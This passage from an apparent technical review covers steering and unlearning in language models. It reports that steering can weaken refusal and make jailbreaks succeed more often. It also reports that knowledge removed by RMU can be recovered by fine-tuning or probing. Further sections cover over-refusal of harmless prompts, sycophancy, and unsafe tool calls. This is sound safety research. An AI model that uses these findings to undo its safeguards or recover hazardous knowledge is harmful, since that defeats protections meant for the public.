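Goyal and Daumé tried to protect safety by including harmful requests with refusals among the examples used to find the steering directions. One method also removed part of the overlap between needless and justified refusal. They chose steering strengths that balanced compliance with harmless prompts against compliance with harmful ones. Leaving out the harmful examples gave similar results, so including them made little difference against jailbreaks.

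This may be because the activations of harmful prompts with jailbreak text are much closer to those of harmless prompts than the activations of plain harmful prompts are. A push that makes the model more willing to answer harmless prompts would then also affect harmful requests that look harmless. Goyal and Daumé base this explanation on a two-dimensional plot of activations that have thousands of dimensions, so it is plausible but not proven.

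Steering behaviors other than refusal can also reduce accuracy. Steering the models to trust a supplied text over their own knowledge raised accuracy by 8 to 27 points on questions with a corrected text, but lowered it by 10 to 25 points when the text was irrelevant.

Goyal and Daumé report only one strength for each combination, so lower strengths might still give developers a usable window. Checking this would require measuring jailbreak safety, as well as over-refusal and capability, at several strengths.

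### Steering on unrelated concepts

An intervention can weaken refusal unintentionally. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models to make them more convenient to use, with one direction that made them more compliant and another that made them write in JSON, a standard data format. The JSON direction increased the share of correctly formatted answers by 6 to 13 points. The compliance direction lowered refusal of 100 harmless prompts from 9% to 6% in one model, 2% to 0% in another and 18% to 1% in the third.

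Both kinds of steering made the models easier to jailbreak, and in some cases automated attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a change in the first few words of the answer. Steering makes a model less likely to open with, for example, an apology, and without such an opening it tends to go on to give the harmful answer. For the model that had refused only 2% of harmless prompts, steering would reduce safety in exchange for at most two more answers per hundred such prompts.

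Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering a model in even a random direction can weaken refusal. In the first version, random steering raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features for harmless concepts weakened refusal slightly more. The later conference version lowers the range to between 1% and 13% and describes the harmless features as comparable to random directions.

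A direction that weakened refusal of one request often had no effect on another, so developers can't simply list the dangerous features. As steering grew stronger, harmful compliance rose and then fell, because Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent answers as safe and strong steering made the output break down. A developer who looked only at harmful compliance could mistake that breakdown for a recovery in safety.

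#### Is overlap with the refusal direction to blame?

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models at seven strengths towards and away from traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. Jailbreaks became easier when the steering direction pointed away from refusal and harder when it pointed towards it. For the jailbreak with the clearest effect, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between steering directions in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

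Refusals of harmless prompts followed the same pattern. Stronger steering towards self-awareness made Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests, so a developer who measured only over-refusal would have seen an improvement. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, a direction that overlapped positively with refusal, made the same models refuse many more harmless requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction does not easily explain the results for random directions in *The Rogue Scalpel*. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any fixed direction, so it barely overlaps with the refusal direction. But Korznikov and colleagues used pushes comparable in length to the activations, which makes overdose a likely cause. Both explanations could be right, with overlap mattering more for learned directions and overdose for very strong pushes.

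Even for learned directions, overlap with the refusal direction only partly explains the change in jailbreak success. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal uses several directions, as Joad and colleagues also found, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed. A developer therefore can't show that a steering vector is safe by checking its angle to the refusal direction, and needs to test it on harmful prompts, with and without jailbreak text, at every strength being considered.

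## Does unlearning hazardous knowledge leave a usable window?

Anyone who removes a model's refusal can use whatever the model learned in training. Unlearning aims to remove the hazardous knowledge itself, so that a model that no longer refuses still can't help much with, for example, a biological weapon. It meets the efficacy floor when the model scores low enough on a test of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP. The damage limit covers everything the model should keep, including the harmless virology and computer security closest to the hazardous material.

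### The parts of an RMU dose

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both the test and RMU, which later papers often use as their point of comparison. RMU trains a model on two losses at once. For one token at a chosen layer, let a be the activation in the original model and a′ the activation in the model under training. Then:

forget loss = ‖a′ − c·u‖², on forget-set text

retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖², on retain-set text

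total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

Here u is a random unit vector. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a forum post on how the method works, explains that u stays the same throughout training and that the user fixes c and the layer in advance. The forget loss is smallest when all hazardous text produces the same activation, c·u, which gives the later layers no information about the text's subject.

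Several settings make up the dose:

- **Push size (c).** A larger c puts the target further from the model's normal activations.
- **Retain weight (α).** A larger α holds the retain-set activations more firmly in place, so raising it lowers the dose.
- **Layers.** *The WMDP Benchmark* measures both losses at one layer and changes the weights of only that layer and the two before it. Other researchers edit a single layer, or all of them.
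- **Training steps and learning rate.** Together they set how far the weights move towards the target.

A sweep over training steps gives a different pair of window curves for each choice of c and α, and the right values depend on what the user wants to remove. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used c = 5 and α = 2,400 to remove a programming skill from Qwen3-8B, but c = 10 and α = 100 to remove facts about films from the same model. They measured activations relative to their typical length, so c = 5 means a target five times as long as a typical activation.

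A simple case shows what c and α can't do. Suppose that a hazardous text and a harmless one produce the same activation a, and that every change to the weights moves both in the same way. The total loss is then smallest at

a′ = a + (c·u − a)/(1 + α)

If the model gives a hazardous text and a harmless text the same activations, RMU moves both halfway to the target with α = 1 and about 1% of the way with α = 100. No setting moves the hazardous text's activations without also moving the harmless text's. RMU can therefore be selective only where the model already gives the two kinds of text different activations.

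### What RMU achieved in 2024

*The WMDP Benchmark* reports one RMU setting for each of three chat models. MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10. The other scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25%.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
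| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

After correction for guessing, Zephyr lost 84% of its measured biosecurity knowledge and kept 97% of its MMLU score. All three models stay well within a limit of five points lost on MMLU. They would also all meet a WMDP limit of 35%, but their biosecurity scores would exceed a limit of 30%.

Three older methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr, lowering its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and still leaving biosecurity accuracy between 44% and 60%. The first version of RMU had the same lead in a search over many settings, so the result doesn't depend on one favorable choice of settings. RMU also lowered accuracy on 122 biosecurity questions that the researchers had judged too sensitive to publish. Two years later, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that a newer method, UUE, scores lower than RMU on both parts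 of WMDP in two small models, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

The MMLU average hides sharp losses in two subjects. After unlearning, Zephyr largely kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. Because MMLU has 57 subjects, a 30-point fall in each of two subjects would lower an unweighted average by only about one point.

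The retain set is part of the cause. The researchers had collected harmless biology and security texts for it, but the method worked better with Wikipedia articles, because text close to the target helped the model relearn the knowledge being removed. Wikipedia alone gives RMU little information about where harmless virology ends and hazardous virology begins. The researchers left chemistry knowledge in place because they weren't sure that the safety gain would outweigh the damage to general capability. In effect, they judged without running the sweep that chemistry might have no usable window.

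#### Has the knowledge gone?

*The WMDP Benchmark* reports two pieces of evidence that the unlearning method RMU removed hazardous knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the RMU models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than guessing would. An automated attack got the original Yi-34B to answer two hazardous prompts in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

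By contrast, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU as mostly flooding the activations with "junk" when the text is hazardous, which makes the output incoherent. Removing the junk with a simple intervention restored most of the model's coherence and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. A model may therefore still have knowledge that one method fails to extract.

If RMU works mainly by adding junk to the model's activations, it deliberately overdoses the model on hazardous prompts. The collapse in capability that would count as damage in a steering experiment is the intended effect on those prompts. Off-target damage occurs when the same collapse spreads to harmless prompts.

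### Finding a setting that works

Published results usually come from the best setting the researchers found. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU with gradient ascent and gradient difference. Both gradient methods train a model to make the forget-set text less likely, and gradient difference also trains it on text it should keep. The study applied all three methods to Llama-3-8B, together with AWQ, a common compression method that stores each weight in four bits.

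Of the three unlearning methods, only RMU came near to removing hazardous knowledge (measured by WMDP) while keeping general knowledge (measured by MMLU). It brought the WMDP score down to 27% and left MMLU at 56%. Gradient difference brought WMDP down to 24%, the level of guessing, but left MMLU at 42% at most. Gradient ascent left WMDP at 43% and MMLU at 47%, so the model lost general knowledge and kept much of its hazardous knowledge.

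Compression also changed how well a given strength of unlearning worked. With GPTQ, a different compression method, RMU's WMDP score differed by 18 points depending on whether the model was compressed or unlearned first, and unlearning was less effective after compression. A developer who finds a window on the full-precision model can't assume that the same settings will work on a compressed one.

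In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched over settings for nine methods on models that accept images as well as text. In many of the untuned settings, the models lost knowledge they were meant to keep as fast as knowledge they were meant to forget, so no strength would have been usable. Small changes in settings could also reverse which method did better. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly beat another method, KL Min, which seemed to have no effect, but at 0.00005 KL Min won by a wide margin.

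Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in text-only models in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. A learning rate that produced forgetting in one model made another collapse, so they tuned every combination of method and model separately. This is careful practice, but a developer with a new model has to repeat the search.

### Losses that standard tests miss

MMLU has few questions on the topics nearest to a biosecurity forget set. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested for damage on those topics. They took keywords from 200 samples of the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. They discarded invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget-set text, because unlearning might be meant to remove those answers. This left 105 of the 1,000 questions. Another language model rated the answers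 of the original Zephyr-7B and of its published RMU version.

| | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on nearby questions (1 to 10) | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Answers to nearby questions with the lowest rating | 0% | 45.7% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| ARC, easy questions | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 | 6.96 |

An answer with the lowest rating is typically incomplete or gibberish. The RMU model couldn't give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. With 105 questions, the 45.7% has a margin of error of about ten points. Even the low end of that range is far above any plausible damage limit, yet the model would have passed on the standard benchmarks in the table.

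Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to write valid questions that the RMU model would answer badly. They kept the most successful questions and removed near-duplicates, which left 75. The original model's answers to these averaged 7.7, while 98.7% of the RMU model's answers got the lowest rating. Because the researchers selected questions the RMU model failed on, the 98.7% shows that many such failures exist but not how often an ordinary user would meet one. The 45.7% is the better guide to that, because they wrote the questions behind it without reference to the RMU model.

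Ko and colleagues got similar results with three other methods, which they used to remove harmful advice about drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B. Between 32% and 75% of the answers to closely related questions got the lowest rating, while MMLU accuracy changed by no more than about two points.

Repairing the damage was difficult. When the researchers retrained one unlearned model on the questions it no longer answered well, its answers to nearby questions recovered fully, but some of the harmful content also returned. A classifier flagged 10% or 90% of its answers to harmful prompts, depending on the retraining method, compared with none before. The researchers then added those questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the model began to fail on other nearby questions. Over three rounds, the share of nearby questions whose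 answers got the lowest rating went from 38.5% to 8%, then 65%, then 28%.

How much this matters depends on the damage limit. Some developers might accept a model that can't discuss virology if it also can't help make a virus. But they would need to set a limit for virology itself, because a limit on the overall MMLU score doesn't specify how much virology knowledge the model can lose.

### A lower bound on the cost of forgetting

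Chew and colleagues give a mathematical argument that some damage is unavoidable. Let θ stand for a model's weights and θ₀ for their values before unlearning. The function s_target(θ) scores the knowledge that the model should forget, and s_heldout(θ) scores knowledge that it should keep. Either could be, for example, the average log-probability of the correct answers. Forgetting succeeds when s_target is at or below a threshold τ, so the required amount of forgetting is

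γ = s_target(θ₀) − τ

Three constants describe how the scores respond when the weights move:

- **K** is the most that the target score can change per unit of distance.
- **ε₀** is the fastest that the held-out score could improve as the weights start to leave θ₀. It should be small, because training has already made the model good at what it knows.
- **μ** measures how strongly the held-out score bends downwards as the weights move further.

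The argument has three steps. To lower the target score by γ, the weights must move a distance of at least γ/K. A move of distance r lowers the held-out score by at least μr²/2 − ε₀r, where the second term allows for the best possible improvement on the way. With r = γ/K, the loss of retained knowledge is at least

μγ²/2K² − ε₀γ/K

This equals (γ/K) · (μγ/2K − ε₀), which is positive only when γ > 2Kε₀/μ. In that case, moving further than γ/K raises the minimum loss. With less forgetting, the improvement could cancel the penalty, so the bound no longer guarantees any loss.

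Take K = 1, μ = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.01, so that the bound is positive when γ is above 0.2:

| Forgetting required (γ) | Minimum loss of retained knowledge |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0075 |
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.18 |

Doubling γ from 1 to 2 makes the minimum loss 4.5 times as large. If ε₀ were zero, the minimum loss would be exactly proportional to γ². The small-dose formula for steering is also quadratic, because there too the model starts at or near its best point.

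A positive minimum narrows the window, because every strength that causes enough forgetting also does some damage. The minimum rules out a window entirely only if it is above the damage limit. With these constants and a damage limit of 0.1, that happens when γ is above about 1.5. Below that, a user might still have a window, as when γ is 1 and the bound is 0.04, but the bound doesn't guarantee one because the actual loss can be much larger than the minimum.

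The weak point is μ, because the bound holds only if the held-out score bends downwards in every direction the weights could move, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. A model with billions of weights may well have directions that change the target knowledge without affecting a given set of held-out questions, and methods that update weights selectively try to find them. If such directions exist, μ is zero and the bound disappears. To a large extent, then, the proof assumes the entanglement that makes forgetting damage other capabilities, and experiments are still needed to establish whether real models have it.

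If a model learned something through fine-tuning, returning to its earlier weights removes that knowledge without damaging the capabilities it had before. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented people and facts, which researchers first teach the model by fine-tuning. In both models that Chew and colleagues tried, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed during the first pass through the forget set, while knowledge from pre-training faded much more slowly. A window measured on invented facts is therefore likely to be wider than the window for hazardous knowledge that a model learned in pre-training.

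### Removing a programming skill

Hazardous capability includes skills as well as facts. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested whether unlearning can remove either from models whose weights anyone can download. They used the programming language Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, and facts about geography and films as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They set limits in advance on the damage the Perl edits could do. The model's success rate could not fall by ten points or more in either Python or Bash, two other programming languages, and its loss on general text could not rise by 0.05 or more.

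Perl ability was measured by running the model's programs against tests, with four attempts at each of 33 problems. One run applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and checked the model often. The share of attempts that worked fell slowly from 94% to 45.5% (60 of 132) over 367 training steps, then dropped to 11.4% (15 of 132) in the next six.

A sudden drop isn't necessarily bad, since steeper curves opened a window in the worked example with Hill curves. The problem with the all-layer edit is that its drop wasn't selective. In a pilot run, the model immediately began giving truncated or empty answers after edits to three spread-out layers or to all 36, whereas after an edit to layer 6 alone, the failed programs still looked like Perl. When Proud and Fram tried to stop five new all-layer runs at the right moment, three exceeded the Bash limit before they reached the Perl target. After they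 added Bash to the text that the model should retain, all five runs exceeded the Bash limit before reaching the Perl target.

During training, an operator can track the probability the model assigns to correct Perl solutions without running any programs. This doesn't solve the problem, because the same value can accompany very different losses of Perl ability. With the unlearning method RepNoise, all eight runs crossed a chosen value at step 27 or 28, and by then the model had lost 76% to 93% of its ability to write working Perl. With NPO, the model had lost only 8% to 15% at the same value.

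#### Fewer layers, cleaner stops

Proud and Fram then compared edits to different numbers of layers, with five runs each. A run counted as a clean stop if at least one checkpoint had lost about half of the model's Perl ability and was within every limit. Editing layer 6 alone gave a clean stop in 5 of 5 runs. Editing 3, 9, 18 or 36 layers, or 3 random ones, gave a clean stop in 0 to 2 of 5. Clean stops were easier to get with the film facts. Every choice of layers gave at least two, and the single layer gave one in every run.

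The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. Changing the number of layers also changed which layers the edit covered, which weights it trained and how strong the dose was, so the number alone may not explain the difference. With only five runs per setting, the Wilson intervals are wide, at 57% to 100% for 5 out of 5 and 12% to 77% for 2 out of 5. The researchers picked the Perl stopping points afterwards from saved checkpoints, which is easier than stopping a run in real time. The target was also lenient, because a model that passed could still solve about 40% of the Perl problems, too many to count as removal if the skill were dangerous.

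Even these modest edits didn't last when Proud and Fram fine-tuned all five clean single-layer models on just eight Perl examples. Each model regained at least half of the performance it had lost, so one that had fallen from 94% to 41% would return to 67% or more.

They also tried four methods that first locate the weights or features behind a piece of knowledge and then edit only those. None clearly beat an untargeted edit. In one case, the targeted edit lowered accuracy on film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it damaged neighbouring facts.

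#### Facts the model recognises but doesn't state

A model that can't produce an answer may still recognise it. Proud and Fram ran 24 versions of RMU on geography facts in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The eight that edited the deepest layer lowered accuracy to between 47% and 60% when the researchers took the most likely of several completions as the model's answer. But when they asked the model about each candidate separately and chose the one with the highest probability of "Yes", they got the right answer every time in all eight runs. All 24 versions also exceeded the damage limits.

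Two versions of Qwen3-8B trained to refuse geography questions behaved similarly. Both refused all 159 test questions but still recognised the facts. When a much smaller model suggested possible answers and the right one was among them, the refusing models picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. However, this method gave no advantage to someone who wanted the answers. Over all 159 questions, it found 84% of them, while simply taking the small model's most frequent suggestion found 85%.

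Chew and colleagues saw an even sharper split in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images. After RMU, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the target people and objects fell from 89% to 2%. When the questions named the subject in words, accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%. The model had lost little besides the link between the picture and the name. An efficacy floor should therefore apply to the question format in which the model does best, but WMDP tests only multiple-choice questions.

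#### Edits that vanish when the model is saved

Training software usually stores each weight to about seven significant digits, but released models often use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three. Converting to bf16 rounds each weight to the nearest available value, so a change of less than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight can disappear. Near 0.0123, for example, the available values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00001 rounds back to the original value, while a change of 0.0001 remains.

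Gentle unlearning makes changes of about this size. In the first Perl runs with two other unlearning methods, Proud and Fram found that the effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than during training. A developer who measured the window during training would have released a model with a much weaker dose. However, the evidence comes from a single seed, and the saved copies also ran with less precise arithmetic, which may account for some of the gap. A larger follow-up with four methods was inconclusive.

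Rounding can erase relearning in the same way. In the gentlest fine-tuning runs, rounding removed 82% of the Perl ability the model had regained (interval 51% to just over 100%). At learning rates ten times higher or more, almost all of the regained ability survived, so rounding gives no real protection. These results are a reason to measure efficacy and damage on the exact file users will receive.

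### Resistance to relearning as a third condition

For a model with public weights, a usable strength also has to keep working after someone tries to undo the edit. Let R(s) be the best performance on the target that anyone can recover from a model unlearned at strength s, in any question format and within a fixed budget of effort. The window becomes

W = {s : E(s) ≥ floor, D(s) ≤ limit and R(s) ≤ τ}

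Proud and Fram state their goal in nearly this form. The definition has to include the budget, because someone with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch, making any edit to the weights irrelevant. If the budget includes doing nothing, R(s) also covers the untouched model, so the third condition can replace the efficacy floor.

Adding a condition can only shrink the window, and in the Perl experiments it left no usable window. The single-layer edits met the floor and the damage limits but failed on R(s) after eight examples, while the wider edits mostly exceeded the damage limits. Making an edit harder to undo generally requires more strength, which raises the lower edge of the window, while the upper edge, set by damage, stays the same.

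Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied after training isn't enough on its own to support the safety case for an open-weight model today. Their experiments support this for the methods, budgets and models they tried, none of which had more than 8 billion parameters. Unlearning may also work better or worse on real hazardous knowledge than on Perl and film directors. A dangerous workflow has many steps, and disrupting a few of them might be enough to stop it, but people who want that knowledge may use far more than eight examples to recover it.

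Qian and colleagues scored six methods on all three conditions, using ordinary facts and three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They measured forgetting as the share of its original accuracy that a model lost, and robustness as the share of forgotten answers that stayed forgotten under the most successful of three recovery methods. They measured utility as the share of its original score that a model kept on BBH, the collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

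On one set of facts in Llama-3.1-8B, a method called PALU reached 93% forgetting and 87% robustness but kept only 50% of the model's reasoning score. RMU kept 99% of the reasoning score, but it caused little forgetting, and much of the forgotten knowledge was easy to recover. None of the six methods did well on all three measures in any model. But each method was reported at only one setting per model, so the results don't show how these measures change with the method's strength. A weaker setting of PALU might have preserved more reasoning while still causing enough forgetting.

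The 93% also needs careful interpretation because, elsewhere in the same paper, PALU's forgetting score on the same model is 21% for direct questions and ranges from −26% to 81% for six kinds of indirect question. A negative score means that the model answered better after unlearning than before. The paper does not specify which facts these results cover. Indirect questions matter because a model may fail to name someone's nationality but still correctly identify the continent their country is on. For most of the methods, answers to indirect questions were also easier to recover.

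The third condition is much less strict for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Users can't edit the weights, and *The WMDP Benchmark* points out that a developer that offers fine-tuning can apply unlearning afterwards, just before deployment. Users could still recover the knowledge through clever questions, but not by having the model relearn it from a few examples. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could use RMU at its 2024 settings if it accepted a WMDP score a few points above guessing and the loss of a good deal of harmless knowledge about virology and computer security.

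## Can a measured window be trusted outside the test that found it?

A measured window can be unreliable for two reasons. The test may have missed damage or overstated the safety effect, so that no window ever existed. Or the window may have been real, but the model is now compressed, running as an agent or working in another language, and the same intervention strength no longer produces the same safety effect or capability damage.

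### Tests that miss the damage

Bhandari and Wade first planned to use MMLU, which would have given a false window. Their method applied the intervention only once per question, so accuracy stayed flat as strength increased. Every strength would therefore have passed any damage limit, however badly it affected longer answers.

They confirmed the fault by steering every token, which cut MMLU accuracy by more than half. This is a positive control, a check that the test can detect damage. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether the intervention is harmless or the test barely applied it.

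### Comparing models at the same effect

Bhandari and Wade wanted to know whether compression makes steering more costly. Compression here means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. If they had compared the versions at the same strength, a compressed model that responded more to steering would have seemed more fragile, when in fact it had only been pushed further. They compared the versions at the same effect instead:

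1. Sweep the strength in the full-precision model and find the largest change in behaviour.
2. Set a target at half of that change.
3. Find the strength at which each version reaches the target.
4. Measure how much GSM8K accuracy each version has lost at that strength, compared with its own unsteered score.

If the full-precision model lost ten points or more at the target, the target was lowered to 40% of the largest change, then to 30%. The comparison therefore covers only effects that the full-precision model can produce with a moderate loss.

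The method failed when the models were steered towards longer answers. If every answer at some strength was a failure, the program recorded a length of zero. Qwen2.5-7B typically wrote 203 tokens without steering and 258 at a strength of 40, so a drop to zero was much larger than any real lengthening. The program treated that drop as the largest change and set the half-effect target at about 102 tokens, half the unsteered length, which the model reached only as its output disappeared. In all 60 runs, the half-effect point fell on a collapse of this kind.

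To fix this, they excluded every strength at which more than 10% of answers failed before looking for the largest effect, because collapsed answers should never count as an effect. In the Qwen example, the target becomes about 230 tokens. They kept the GSM8K scores from the excluded strengths, because a low score from a collapsed model is a correct measurement of damage.

With this correction, longer answers lowered the full-precision models' GSM8K accuracy by less than three points on average. But Bhandari and Wade had already used the faulty targets to choose the strengths at which they measured accuracy. For Qwen and Gemma, the corrected strengths were two to four grid steps from the nearest measurement, so the accuracy losses for those two models are rough estimates.

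### What compression changes

The cleaner comparison used steering towards positive or negative sentiment in three models. Steering damaged capability about as much in the 8-bit models as in the full-precision ones. In the 4-bit models the damage was 1.7 points smaller on average, but the interval runs from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 points larger, so the direction of the difference is uncertain.

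The steering direction derived from each compressed model was almost the same as the full-precision one, with a cosine of at least 0.945. The strength needed for the same effect varied more, from 0.74 to 1.12 times the full-precision strength. At the low end, a user who kept the full-precision strength would apply 1.35 times what was needed. If the window is narrow, that could exceed the damage limit.

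Compression did more harm than steering in one model, Mistral-7B. Its GSM8K score without steering was 54.5% at full precision, 48.0% in 8 bits and 36.5% in 4 bits. The other models lost at most five points in 4 bits. Steering seemed to lower the 4-bit Mistral's score by eight points less than it lowered the full-precision version's. Bhandari and Wade attribute part of this difference to the 4-bit version's lower starting score, which left less room for a further drop.

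A damage limit therefore needs a stated baseline. Suppose steering lowers the 4-bit Mistral's score by three points. The steered model is within a five-point limit measured from the unsteered 4-bit model's score, but it scores 21 points below the model the developer started with.

### When a crash looks like safety

Broken output can also inflate the safety effect if researchers count it as harmless, as happened with strong random steering in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

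Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, set rules against this in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They steered four models towards and away from sycophancy at strengths from −6 to 30. The models also received stored notes about the user, some recording mistaken beliefs. The researchers handled the notes in five ways: leaving them unchanged, adding a warning about how to use them, rewording them all, having a classifier decide whether to keep, reword or drop each one, and removing them all.

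They classed an answer as degenerate if it was empty, shorter than 20 characters or highly repetitive, and excluded these answers from the sycophancy rate. If more than 20% of answers at a setting were degenerate, they reported the result but drew no conclusion from it. If at least 80% were degenerate under all five ways of handling the notes, they recorded a crash and gave no sycophancy rate.

By these rules, Mistral-7B was usable only at strengths between −2.5 and 2.5 and crashed at −6 and 6. Llama-3.1-8B crashed at 20, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5 Mini never crashed. But at strengths of 20 and above, about nine in ten of Phi's answers hit the length limit, so the judges read truncated text.

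A crash rule needs to be paired with an accuracy test, because getting worse at answering can make a model seem less sycophantic even when it passes the rule. When Sharma and colleagues steered Llama away from sycophancy at a strength of 6, sycophancy seemed to fall at several layers. At two of those layers, only 13% and 5% of the answers were degenerate, well within the 20% limit. But the model answered no more than 15% of the questions correctly, so most of its readable answers were wrong.

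A range of strengths without crashes is a window only if the intervention also works there. The most promising setting was Llama at −1.5 with a filter on the stored notes. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 44.0% to 43.3%, and sycophancy fell from 35.8% to 31.3%. But on the 149 questions available for a paired comparison, the fall in sycophancy was not statistically significant for any of the three judges, so the experiment doesn't establish a benefit.

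### Grid edges and empty baselines

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used a stricter rule to choose a strength. They gave models harmful requests together with simulated company tools, such as one that filters job applicants, and steered the models towards or away from harmful tool calls. Negative strengths reduce these calls. They tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction.

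A strength qualified if accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks fell by at most five points and no type of faulty output, such as truncated or repetitive text, became more than five points more common. Among the qualifying strengths, the researchers chose the smallest whose effect was within one standard error of the largest effect, to avoid using a higher strength when the extra effect could be noise.

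They then tested the chosen strengths on new scenarios and on 914 new tool-use tasks; selection had used 86. Tool accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 points, so all the chosen strengths stayed within the limit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a strength of −4 lowered the rate of unsafe calls from 69.5% to 42.8% and reduced tool accuracy by 2.5 points. In the 70-billion-parameter version, a strength of −4, applied along a direction converted from the smaller model, lowered the rate from 48.4% to 13.0% with no measured loss of tool accuracy.

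The results for Qwen3.5-9B are harder to interpret. When the researchers steered it towards unsafe calls, the rule gave a strength of 8, the highest on the grid, so the true upper edge could be anywhere above that. For steering away from unsafe calls, the rule gave zero. None of the 340 unsteered responses in the selection test contained a call that counted as unsafe, so no strength could improve on the baseline.

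That zero came from 340 responses to only 17 scenarios, and on the final scenarios the unsteered model made unsafe calls in 19 of 800 responses. The zero therefore doesn't mean the model was perfectly safe or that steering can't help it. To measure a safety effect, a researcher needs prompts on which the unsteered model fails often enough for an improvement to show.

The choice of judge can also move the lower edge of the window. Bonás and colleagues had three language models judge the tool calls of Llama-3.1-70B. At the same strength, steering reduced unsafe calls by 38.6 points according to one judge and 12.4 according to another. A user who required a 30-point reduction would accept the intervention with the first judge and reject it with the second. Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap when two judges labelled identical answers from Phi. One labelled 6.7% of them sycophantic and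 the other 35.3%, though the second judge gave some answers contradictory labels, marking them as both correct and endorsing the misconception.

### Would a random push do the same?

Adding a steering vector might reduce harmful output because of the vector's length rather than its direction. To check, a researcher can add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and on the same tokens. If they reduce harmful output as much as the chosen vector does, its direction doesn't explain the effect.

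Bonás and colleagues tested three random directions for each setting. Reversing a random direction gives another random direction, so the same tests can serve as controls for steering either way. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe calls at a strength of 4, with and without a system prompt to refuse harmful requests.

| System prompt | Steered away from unsafe calls | Random directions |
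|---|---|---|
| Asks for refusal | −37.0 points | −15.2 to −10.3 points |
| Does not ask for refusal | −26.5 points | −3.7 to +2.7 points |

Without the safety instruction, nearly all of the reduction in unsafe calls depends on the steering direction. With the instruction, steering in random directions cut unsafe calls by 10 to 15 points and barely changed tool accuracy, so up to two-fifths of the 37-point reduction may have little to do with the direction. A researcher who had picked an arbitrary vector might have reported a modest safety window that looked real.

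A direction computed from the same examples but with shuffled labels is also a harder control to beat than a random direction. With the safety instruction in place, it lowered unsafe calls by 27 points. Even a meaningless direction may have more influence than pure noise when it is computed from real prompts.

Steering might also reduce unsafe calls by making the model less likely to use tools at all. Bonás and colleagues computed a direction from whether the model made any tool call, safe or unsafe. Without the safety instruction, steering against this direction cut unsafe calls by 28.1 points, about as much as the safety direction did. However, the model steered with the safety direction still made calls in 903 of the 914 ordinary tasks, compared with 911 before steering, so it kept using tools at least where one was clearly needed.

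Random directions can also be used to measure damage, which the random controls in *How Far Can You Steer?* did not do. In Qwen3.5-9B at a strength of 8, random pushes lowered tool accuracy by 11 to 19 points, while the chosen direction lowered it by less than three. Damage therefore depends on a push's direction as well as its length. The comparison favours the chosen direction, because the researchers picked a strength at which that direction stayed within the damage limit and did not do the same for the random ones. In the other two small models, random pushes lowered accuracy by less than two points.

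Three random directions are too few for a firm conclusion. If the chosen direction were no better than a random one, it would have a one in four chance of ranking first among the four. With 19 random directions, that chance falls to one in twenty. Sharma and colleagues ran no random control, and they acknowledge that any fall in sycophancy could partly reflect a general tendency to disagree.

### From chat to agents

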